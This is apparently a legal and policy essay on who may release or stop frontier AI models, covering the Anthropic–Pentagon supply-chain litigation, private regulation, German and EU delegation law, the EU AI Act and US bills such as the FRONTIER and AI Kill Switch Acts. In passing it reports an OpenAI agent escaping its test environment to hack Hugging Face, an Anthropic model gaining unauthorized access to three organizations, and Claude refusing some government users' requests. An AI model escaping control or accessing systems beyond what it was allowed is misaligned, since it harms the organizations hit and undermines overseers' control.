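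On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a likely saboteur and the second treats it as too important to do without.

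Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On its face, this covered even a uniform supplier that used Claude to answer customers' emails. The formal determination followed on March 3. On March 4 the official who had negotiated with Amodei and had just written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

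### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws for the designations, and Congress had assigned challenges under each law to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in one case. On April 8, after her ruling, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation at issue in the other. It weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

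Lin gave her final judgment on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25. The two courts disagreed on almost every important issue.

| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on the military's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
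| What that person might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish it for speaking out? | Yes | No |
| Did it get a fair hearing? | No, because it was owed one before the penalty | Yes, because it could respond promptly afterwards |

The wording explains part of this, because an American company arguing over a contract is certainly a person but not obviously an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, pointed out that Anthropic admits training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that Claude had sometimes refused government users' requests. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The department could therefore reasonably doubt that the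 model would do what the department needed.

The judges also saw the same events differently. When Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation was based on a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Lin also found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has it, so the two contractual limits depended entirely on the department honoring them.

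Katsas's reading is broad. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so if ordinary safety training counts as manipulation, an official could designate any of these labs. By Lin's account, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association, objects to the uncertainty this creates for contractors. The majority could reply that the department must still find the exclusion necessary for national security. That is a real requirement, though judges rarely second-guess such findings in wartime.

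The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion. At the argument in May, she had called it "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Her position seems more natural, because "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious tampering, and a supplier that openly states what it won't sell is doing something quite different. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own record points to other kinds of threat.

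On free speech, the two courts considered the same timeline. Lin stressed the government's words, including a complaint in a memo about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department kept buying from it and acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he accepted that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

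Katsas has the stronger argument about the lost contracts, but the wider measures are much harder to explain that way. A department that only wants a supplier with different terms does not need to stop its other suppliers from buying the rejected company's products for unrelated work, and Lin found that no statute let Hegseth do so.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, warning that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 did not survive its review. The case was still open in November. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own supply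 chain under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling against the broader ban still stands.

### Who should limit weapons and surveillance?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and many people who dislike his methods would agree that a company should not have that power. Unlike the president, Amodei was not elected, and companies that make missiles do not choose the targets.

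A general should listen to a missile company about how far its missile can fly, because a supplier knows better than its customer how well its product works. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely on these grounds, saying the product was not good enough. His objection to surveillance was different. The worry there is that Claude would work too well, and that the government could assemble a detailed picture of ordinary people's lives without breaking any law. How much of that a country should allow is a political question, and an AI company has no special knowledge of the answer.

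A supplier's limits are also weak because they bind only that company's product. Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". The public could not settle that disagreement by reading a statute.

The executive's answer is "all lawful uses", which defers to Congress only where Congress has passed a law. Where the executive writes the rules itself, its promise to follow them limits it less than it appears to. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, for example, is a Defense Department directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite its own directives. On surveillance, the law restricts wiretaps much more tightly than it restricts buying personal data from brokers.

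That leaves Congress, which has the constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces as well as to pay for them. It has used this power on equally sensitive matters. In 2015 it limited interrogators across the government to the methods in an Army manual, after years in which the president's lawyers had decided what was allowed. It could require a human decision before a weapon kills someone, or a warrant before an agency uses AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. The military might reasonably object that a rigid rule on weapons would make it too slow against an enemy with no such rule, but members of Congress can hear that argument and vote on it.

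Until Congress acts, there is a good case for letting suppliers refuse the military. A refusal does not stop the military from acting, because it can buy elsewhere or build its own. The supplier should lose the contract and nothing more. If the government can also cut the company off from its other customers, no supplier will tell the Pentagon anything unwelcome, including that a product is unreliable.

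### The case for lab discretion

Military contracts are unusual because the customer is the government. For most other decisions, the argument for leaving labs alone starts with their greater knowledge of their own models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why outsiders know so little. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, and inventors must publish how an invention works to patent it. But a frontier model stays on the lab's computers, protected by trade secret law, and the lab's staff have signed confidentiality agreements. University researchers cannot afford to build their own frontier models. Most of what governments know is what the companies have chosen to tell them.

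Hadfield proposes a national registry rather than leaving the decision to labs. Labs would confidentially report how they trained a model, what tests they ran and what dangers they know of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could stop a dangerous one quickly by suspending its registration. Her proposal largely answers the argument that labs should decide because they know more, since Congress can order them to hand over what they know. Congress would still have to set a standard for suspending a registration, because an official with that power can recall a model.

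Speed is a better argument for leaving decisions to the labs. Labs update their models almost weekly and can fix a flaw the day after they find it, and no agency works that quickly. This supports leaving routine changes and emergency repairs to the labs, but it is a much weaker reason to let them decide when to release a new generation of models, which they plan for months.

Labs can also appeal to ownership and free speech. They paid for these models, and a company may usually refuse to sell. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles about privacy, political freedom and avoiding harm, and a lab might argue that forcing it to remove such principles would be like forcing a newspaper to change its editorial line. Courts have not settled this question. Both arguments support a lab's right to refuse a deployment much better than its right to go ahead with one, because owning something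 does not include a right to harm others with it.

Distrust of politicians is another serious objection to giving the government power over releases. Trump's post about a "woke" company was not neutral safety regulation, and anyone who supports giving the government this power has to imagine the president they like least using it. But the president put heavy pressure on Anthropic without any general law on frontier models, so the objection is also an argument for narrow statutes and open procedures.

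### Other people's risks

A lab's managers gain from a release, but much of the danger falls on people who have no dealings with the lab. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer. They could sue, but they would have to show that the lab was at fault, and the lab would blame the criminal.

Even a perfect right to sue would not be enough for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a release would earn a lab $5 billion and carries a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the profit. But if the lab is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and the release looks like a good bet. (Customers benefit too, which would change the sum but not the gap between the lab's view and everyone else's.)

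People at the labs often care about safety for its own sake, and they would also live with the consequences of an unsafe release. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is some evidence that this affects what labs do, but its February change of policy suggests that it may not be enough when rivals keep going. If a lab says it can't reasonably stop alone, that is a strong argument for a rule that applies to all labs.

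### Hiring private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary compromise in which the government would authorize and oversee several private bodies that regulate labs. A lab that joined would have to satisfy one of these bodies that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue it in tort, the law of civil wrongs, over a customer's misuse of its models. Labs that didn't join would keep their ordinary liability.

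Ball thinks a single government agency would be too slow and would face the wrong political incentives. Several private auditors could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. They would examine the whole company rather than one model at a time, which makes sense when models change so often. They could also pass safety information between labs in cases where sharing it directly might break antitrust law.

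Hadfield developed a related idea, regulatory markets, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The main difference from Ball's scheme is that participation would be mandatory. A reckless lab could ignore Ball's certifiers and risk being sued, whereas under regulatory markets it would need a regulator's approval to operate.

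Both plans let the companies choose who checks them, which is an obvious weakness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and were paid by the banks selling them. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and a government that can withdraw a regulator's license has some leverage. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a private regulator that lost one client might lose a third of its income, and the government would be reluctant to shut down a regulator that two labs depended on.

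The plans also leave the largest choice to an elected body or an agency. If a private regulator's job is to keep accidents below a certain rate, one of them still has to pick the rate.

### What may a private body decide?

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving unsupervised governmental power to a private body. It does not apply to a lab's control over its own model or to the auditors that labs promised to hire under the White House accord. It would apply if Congress gave private regulators power over labs or anyone else.

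A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum hours with a majority of the miners, and the agreement then bound every other producer. Minimum wages were set in a similar way within each district. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private people power over competitors whose interests might be opposed to their own.

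Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) treats these two cases as marking the doctrine's basic limits.

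The Court relied on the second case when it upheld the phone subsidy in *Consumers' Research* in 2025. A private nonprofit company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the challengers said the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamps its figures. Justice Kagan answered for the majority that it is enough if the figures cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The agency also appoints the company's board and approves its budget.

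An AI law could easily meet that test for standards by having private experts draft the evaluations of hacking ability and an agency adopt them. A law that made every developer follow whatever rules the three largest labs agreed on would look much more like the one in *Carter Coal*, especially to a small company that publishes its model weights and suspects the large labs want it out of the market.

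Enforcement is harder to delegate to private bodies, and the courts of appeals disagree about it. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, objected that the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress amended the law within weeks. The Fifth Circuit has since ruled that the authority's powers to investigate, fine and sue are executive powers, and that the FTC has too little control over them because a penalty takes effect at once unless an official suspends it. An owner under investigation may also settle before the FTC sees the case.

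The Sixth Circuit upheld the same arrangement. It reasoned that officials can review every penalty and that the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to ask permission before it acts. The court was also answering the narrower question of whether the law was invalid in every possible application. By September 2026, parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

The D.C. Circuit has taken a position between them in a case about the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms generally have to belong to FINRA. When FINRA tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities, the court ruled in November 2024 that it probably could not do so until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Otherwise, expulsion would put Alpine out of business before any official had looked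 at the case. The court let FINRA continue its own hearing in the meantime.

Under regulatory markets, a private regulator that could block a model's release would have a power much like FINRA's power to expel its members. A lab might survive a delay that would put a small broker out of business, but a model delayed six months may be obsolete, and a later ruling in the lab's favor would not undo that loss. Congress could avoid the problem by having the private regulator recommend a block and leaving the decision to order it to an agency. In an emergency, the agency could act within hours, with a fuller review afterwards.

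Ball's plan looks safer because labs join voluntarily, but it binds third parties who never agreed to it. If a certifier approves a lab and a customer later uses the lab's model to attack a hospital, the hospital loses its right to sue the lab. Its lawyers could argue that a company paid by the lab had taken away their client's legal rights, which is close to the complaint in *Carter Coal*. Congress could reasonably reply that it may limit liability by statute, and that here it would be doing so itself, with the certificate as a condition. That reply would be much stronger if an agency had approved the certifier's standards and could cancel a certificate.

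The Constitution allows very light government supervision of private regulators. An agency with two overworked employees could approve every recommendation it received and still satisfy *Consumers' Research*. If Congress wants private regulators because the government lacks expertise, it still has to pay for enough expertise within government to tell when those regulators are wrong.

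## How do Germany and the European Union mark off the legislature's decisions?

German judges require parliament to settle essential questions itself, above all those that affect basic rights, rather than leave them to ministers or officials. German lawyers call this the essential-matters doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*). It sounds much stricter than the American rule, which lets Congress leave almost any choice to an agency if the statute gives some guidance. The European Union's treaties contain a rule similar to Germany's, which has already influenced how the EU regulates frontier models.

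### After Weimar

In March 1933 the parliament of the Weimar Republic passed an Enabling Act that let Hitler's government make laws without it. The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, wanted to prevent a repetition. Article 80(1) requires a statute that lets a minister issue regulations to specify the content, purpose and scope of that power (Bloch and Katz 2026, *Taking Legality Seriously*).

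Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has enforced this fairly flexibly. In 1958 it upheld a law that let the economics minister set prices, but warned that an executive with too few restrictions ends up deciding in the legislature's place.

Article 80(1) covers only regulations, but in the 1970s the court applied the same idea to other actions by officials. In 1977, for example, it held that a state's legislature, rather than its education ministry, had to decide whether schools would teach sex education.

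### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972, officials granted a first construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, a type of reactor designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued.

The Atomic Energy Act allowed a license only if the applicant took every precaution that existing science and technology showed to be necessary, and it had no separate rules for breeder reactors. The appeals court in Münster thought that plutonium posed such dangers to public safety and civil liberties that parliament should have set specific rules for these reactors. OVG Muenster's *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1977) therefore found the licensing provision unconstitutional as far as it covered breeder reactors, and the question went to the Constitutional Court.

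In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Constitutional Court disagreed. It held that parliament has no monopoly on important decisions. The Basic Law gives some of them to the chancellor and the president, who have their own democratic legitimacy even though voters do not elect them directly. But only the legislature may make decisions that deeply affect citizens' freedom and equality. The court included among these the decision to permit nuclear energy and the basic rules on who needs a license.

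It then held that parliament had already made that decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which covered breeder reactors too. Parliament did not have to vote on them separately or declare that it accepted their risks. By the same reasoning, a legislature that passed a licensing law for frontier models would not need to vote again on each new generation.

Applying an old statute to a new technology is one sign of a major question, so an American court might have been more suspicious. But the German act was about nuclear installations, so officials were not claiming power over an unfamiliar industry.

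### A standard that moves with science

Another question in the farmer's case was whether "necessary" precautions were too vague a standard. The court compared three phrases a legislature can use for technical safety.

A law can refer to generally recognized technical rules. Officials then only have to find out what most practicing engineers think, but the rules will lag behind the newest technology. A law can instead require the state of the art, which is more current but harder for a judge to establish. The Atomic Energy Act used the most demanding standard, "existing science and technology." Under it, a plant cannot get a license if scientists consider a precaution necessary but nobody can yet build it.

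The court approved the moving standard because it thought fixed rules would make reactors less safe. It reasoned that parliament could not rewrite the act every time engineers learned something, and that officials could keep up more easily. The court called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and accepted that it left some legal uncertainty.

This is a serious argument against the imaginary Named Hazards Act, whose list of dangers would start to go out of date as soon as Congress passed it. The argument would not make the act unconstitutional, because the German court left the choice between open and precise wording to the legislature. The moving standard also suits reactors better than frontier models. Nuclear engineers could usually say which precautions a cooling system needed, but AI researchers still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities.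 An official applying "existing science" to a model would therefore have to decide much more without settled science than one applying it to a reactor.

### Unknown risks, and looking again

Nobody could rule out an accident at Kalkar. The court held that the act still allowed a license if the probability of an accident was as low as possible, and that the probability had to be lower the worse the potential harm. Parliament could let officials decide how much of this residual risk was acceptable. The American rule is looser than the German one but allows the same thing here, since Justice Scalia said in *Whitman* that Congress need not specify how much harm is too much.

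The German court also held that the constitution may oblige the legislature to re-examine a law if unforeseen developments cast doubt on its original policy. American doctrine has no such requirement. Kalkar was only a prototype, and the court expected parliament to decide about industrial use in the 1990s at the earliest. If the feared dangers became probable in the meantime, parliament would have to act.

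Unlike the nondelegation doctrine, this duty applies when a legislature does nothing. But it is weak, because the court let politicians judge whether the dangers had become probable. A parliament that didn't want to examine the dangers could put off that judgment for a long time.

The promised vote on industrial breeders never came. Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the party governing the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the plant never got its operating permit. The project ended in March 1991, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. Parliament had made the essential decision in favor of nuclear energy, but the people who controlled the permits could still keep this plant from operating.

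Judges did little to restrain the executive. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court relied on Kalkar when it said that courts should not replace the executive's assessment of disputed science with their own, according to *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a brief from the antinuclear doctors' group IPPNW.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament reconsidered nuclear power as a whole and sped up Germany's exit. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016) ruled that it could do so without new findings about danger, although parliament had to compensate the companies for some of their losses. An agency would normally have to cite evidence for such a reversal, but a legislature may decide that the country no longer wants to live with a risk. That is a good reason to give the legislature the basic choice.

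### Article 290

In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, pass most laws together. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them authorize the European Commission, the EU's executive, to add to or amend a law's "non-essential elements" through "delegated acts". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power, and lawmakers must settle the essential elements themselves.

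The EU's Court of Justice explained in 2012 that an element is essential if it requires a political choice. The Council had used a power meant for non-essential matters to adopt rules that let border guards search ships at sea and detain the people on board. The court annulled the rules, partly because they interfered so much with basic rights that the Parliament had to be involved. The case concerned an older procedure, but Article 290 uses the same distinction.

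Article 290 also lets lawmakers reserve the right to revoke a delegation and the right to object to a delegated act before it takes effect. Either the Parliament or the Council can exercise these rights alone.

Congress could not copy this arrangement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an immigration decision. Congress can overrule an agency only by passing another law.

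### Ten septillion operations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before releasing a model.

A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations qualifies, according to the text in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*. Ten thousand chips that each perform a million billion operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. A lab can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

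Lawmakers chose the number and told the Commission to amend it by delegated act when technology makes that necessary. Under the law as adopted, the Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to an amendment, which they can extend by another three. Either may revoke the Commission's power at any time. An objection in the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against the objection.

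Treating the threshold as non-essential is sensible as long as the changes are modest. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt some labs from the extra duties but still cover those with the largest models. Raising it to 10³⁰ would exempt every lab, which would amount to repealing the chapter, and a court should treat that change as essential. The treaty does not specify where between the two a technical update becomes a political choice.

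So far the problem has instead been the Commission's inaction. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 2023 threshold. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and there is no sign that it changed the threshold later that year. The right to object does not help when the Commission leaves an old rule in place.

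### Who can recall a model in Europe?

The Commission can demand information from a lab, test its models and require it to reduce a risk. It can also require the lab to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. A lab that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission takes such measures, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the lab can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

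The Parliament and the Council have a veto over the threshold that determines which labs have extra duties, but they can't object to a recall, even one that takes a product away from millions of people. Article 290 covers only rules of general application, and a recall is a decision about one company.

There is a decent defense of this arrangement, although it looks backward. Legislators are bad judges of individual cases, and a lab can challenge a recall in the EU's General Court. The weakness is that the act allows a recall where it is "necessary and appropriate" without specifying a level of danger. Most leading labs have signed a voluntary code of practice that lets them propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's elected bodies have therefore decided little more than Congress has about how much danger is too much.

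### What the Commission has done so far

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, lawmakers amended the act through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff.

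The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked how labs prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On September 11, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "even recall AI models". By early December, the Commission's only known uses of its new powers were requests for information.

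Two of those requests test how far the act goes. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both labs voluntarily handed over documents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

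Some lawyers doubt that the act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a lab uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows. If the agents were running on unreleased models, the Commission may have no power over the tests that went wrong. Elected lawmakers chose this exemption, presumably with ordinary research in mind. Like American law, it now leaves much of the decision about using a model internally to the lab.

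### Is "essential" clearer than "major"?

Bloch and Katz argue that the major questions doctrine is less unusual than its critics think, because courts in Germany, Israel, India and elsewhere also demand clearer authority for more important actions. They fault American judges for not explaining what makes an action important.

They separate actions that threaten basic rights or the political process from actions that are merely very large. They would always require explicit authorization for the first kind. For the second kind, judges could also consider which branch is better placed to decide. American courts have so far considered only size, while many foreign courts treat an interference with rights as enough by itself to require explicit authorization.

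This would matter if, for example, an agency used an AI model to build profiles of protesters from cheaply bought data. The program might cost too little to raise a question of vast economic significance, but a German court would see at once that it touched basic rights.

An Israeli case in the article shows how an action can become important gradually. In 1948 the prime minister exempted 400 religious students from military service. By 1996 the exemption covered roughly 30,000, and in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a policy of that size needed a statute. An American president who asks one lab to delay one launch is in a similar position to the Israeli prime minister in 1948.

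The German rule limits what parliament may leave undecided, whereas the American major questions doctrine applies to agencies and limits the powers they may claim. Bloch and Katz therefore go too far when they call the foreign rules near-exact analogues of the American doctrine.

| Rule | What the legislature must do | What a court does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| German essential-matters rule | Settle the essential questions itself | Strikes down the statute, or an official act that has no statute behind it |
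| Article 290 | Keep the essential elements in the law | Annuls the delegation or the Commission's act |
| US nondelegation doctrine | Supply an intelligible principle | Strikes down the delegation |
| US major questions doctrine | Say clearly that the agency has the power | Strikes down the agency's action and leaves the statute alone |

The one-sentence law on licensing frontier models would satisfy the major questions doctrine, but it would probably fail in Germany because it does not say what a lab must do to get a license. The imaginary Unacceptable Risk Act has much the same defect. A law that named the interests Congress wanted to protect and required the precautions that existing science shows to be necessary would probably have satisfied the Kalkar judges.

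The word "essential" is still not very precise. The Basic Law protects the freedom to choose and practice an occupation, so nearly every regulation of a business touches a basic right, and judges have to ask how severely. For other matters, the German court asks about "great significance for state and society", which is no clearer than the U.S. Supreme Court's "vast economic and political significance". The Constitutional Court therefore has wide discretion to decide what is essential. The focus on rights helps with surveillance and automated decisions on benefits, but much less with the release of a model, which affects both the lab's freedom to do business and everyone else's safety.

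The German rule also depends on a parliament that can replace a statute the court strikes down for leaving too much open. A German government normally has a majority in parliament, so it can usually get a new statute passed. In the United States, the president's party often lacks the votes. If American judges adopted the German rule, they would probably return more decisions to Congress than it could make, and the labs would still make most of those about frontier models.

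## How do the bills before Congress divide the decision?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on who may release or stop a frontier model, but members had drafted several bills on the question. Like the Remote Access Security Act, these bills will lapse if they do not become law before this Congress ends in January.

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are at an earlier stage. They published an outline for AI safety legislation on November 19, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI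 Safety Legislation* (2026).

### Publishing the plan

Obernolte and Trahan began with a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main duty. Labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for "catastrophic risk" and what thresholds they use. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. Congress would therefore have defined the risk, but each lab would still have set its own thresholds and decided whether to release a model.

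The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same numbers but also requires that the harm come from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger companies must also publish a framework and hire an auditor.

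The largest labs, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier assesses whether the lab has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk.

Under that definition, Congress would list the harms, but a lab and its verifier would have to decide how large a speedup in drug research would justify a small chance of an epidemic. The advocacy group ARI objects that companies with a strong incentive to release their models would still make the first decision. The verifier could not block a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary, so the power to stop a model would at least stay with the government.

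### An emergency brake

The secretary's power to act on such a referral is the main addition to the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, calls FRONTIER "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with "a big stick attached". The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

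The process would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally have to warn the lab and let it fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. The lab would have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, with new findings for each renewal. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

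Only the federal trial court in Washington could review these orders, and it could do so only after an order was final, unless the claim was constitutional. Commerce's June order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under this bill, an order that short would end before a judge could consider whether the facts supported it. The department would have to show its evidence at the hearing, a protection Anthropic did not have, but the secretary would choose the hearing officer.

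The word "imminent" also limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. An official could argue that any model with that chance today poses a present risk, even if the disaster is far off. A lab would answer that Congress must have meant "imminent" to require more than that. The emergency section also does not mention benefits, so a model could satisfy the verifier and still face suspension.

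Even so, this is a much better grant of power than the ones officials relied on in 2026. It names the models, the harms and the official, so it should satisfy the nondelegation and major questions doctrines. It would also be the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, "including the President", may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could sue over any other attempt. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might even apply to an informal request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6.

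An official could get around the clause by giving a different reason, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did when he cited foreign military intelligence. A president could also claim that the Constitution gives him a power Congress cannot take away. Congress put a similar clause in its 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps, and the Bush administration bypassed that law after September 11.

The Commerce Department may raise the computing threshold, but only Congress may lower it. If better methods produce dangerous models with less computing power, bringing those models under the act would require a new law.

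### After something goes wrong

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as FRONTIER. It would give a similar power to a different official, the Homeland Security secretary. The secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The triggers include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported. A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

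These numbers are lower than FRONTIER's, which makes sense if the harm has already happened, because an official has to guess much less when pointing to ten deaths than when predicting fifty. The drawback is that people die before the official can act.

The bill also requires covered developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. No lab can do this once it has published a model's weights, so depending on how courts read the requirement, it could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most powerful models. Such a ban might be good policy, but Congress should debate it explicitly.

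The two bills would also need some reconciling if both passed. FRONTIER allows no other federal way to deal with an imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly refers to it, so it could be unclear which secretary a lab had to obey.

### A test that cannot stop a release

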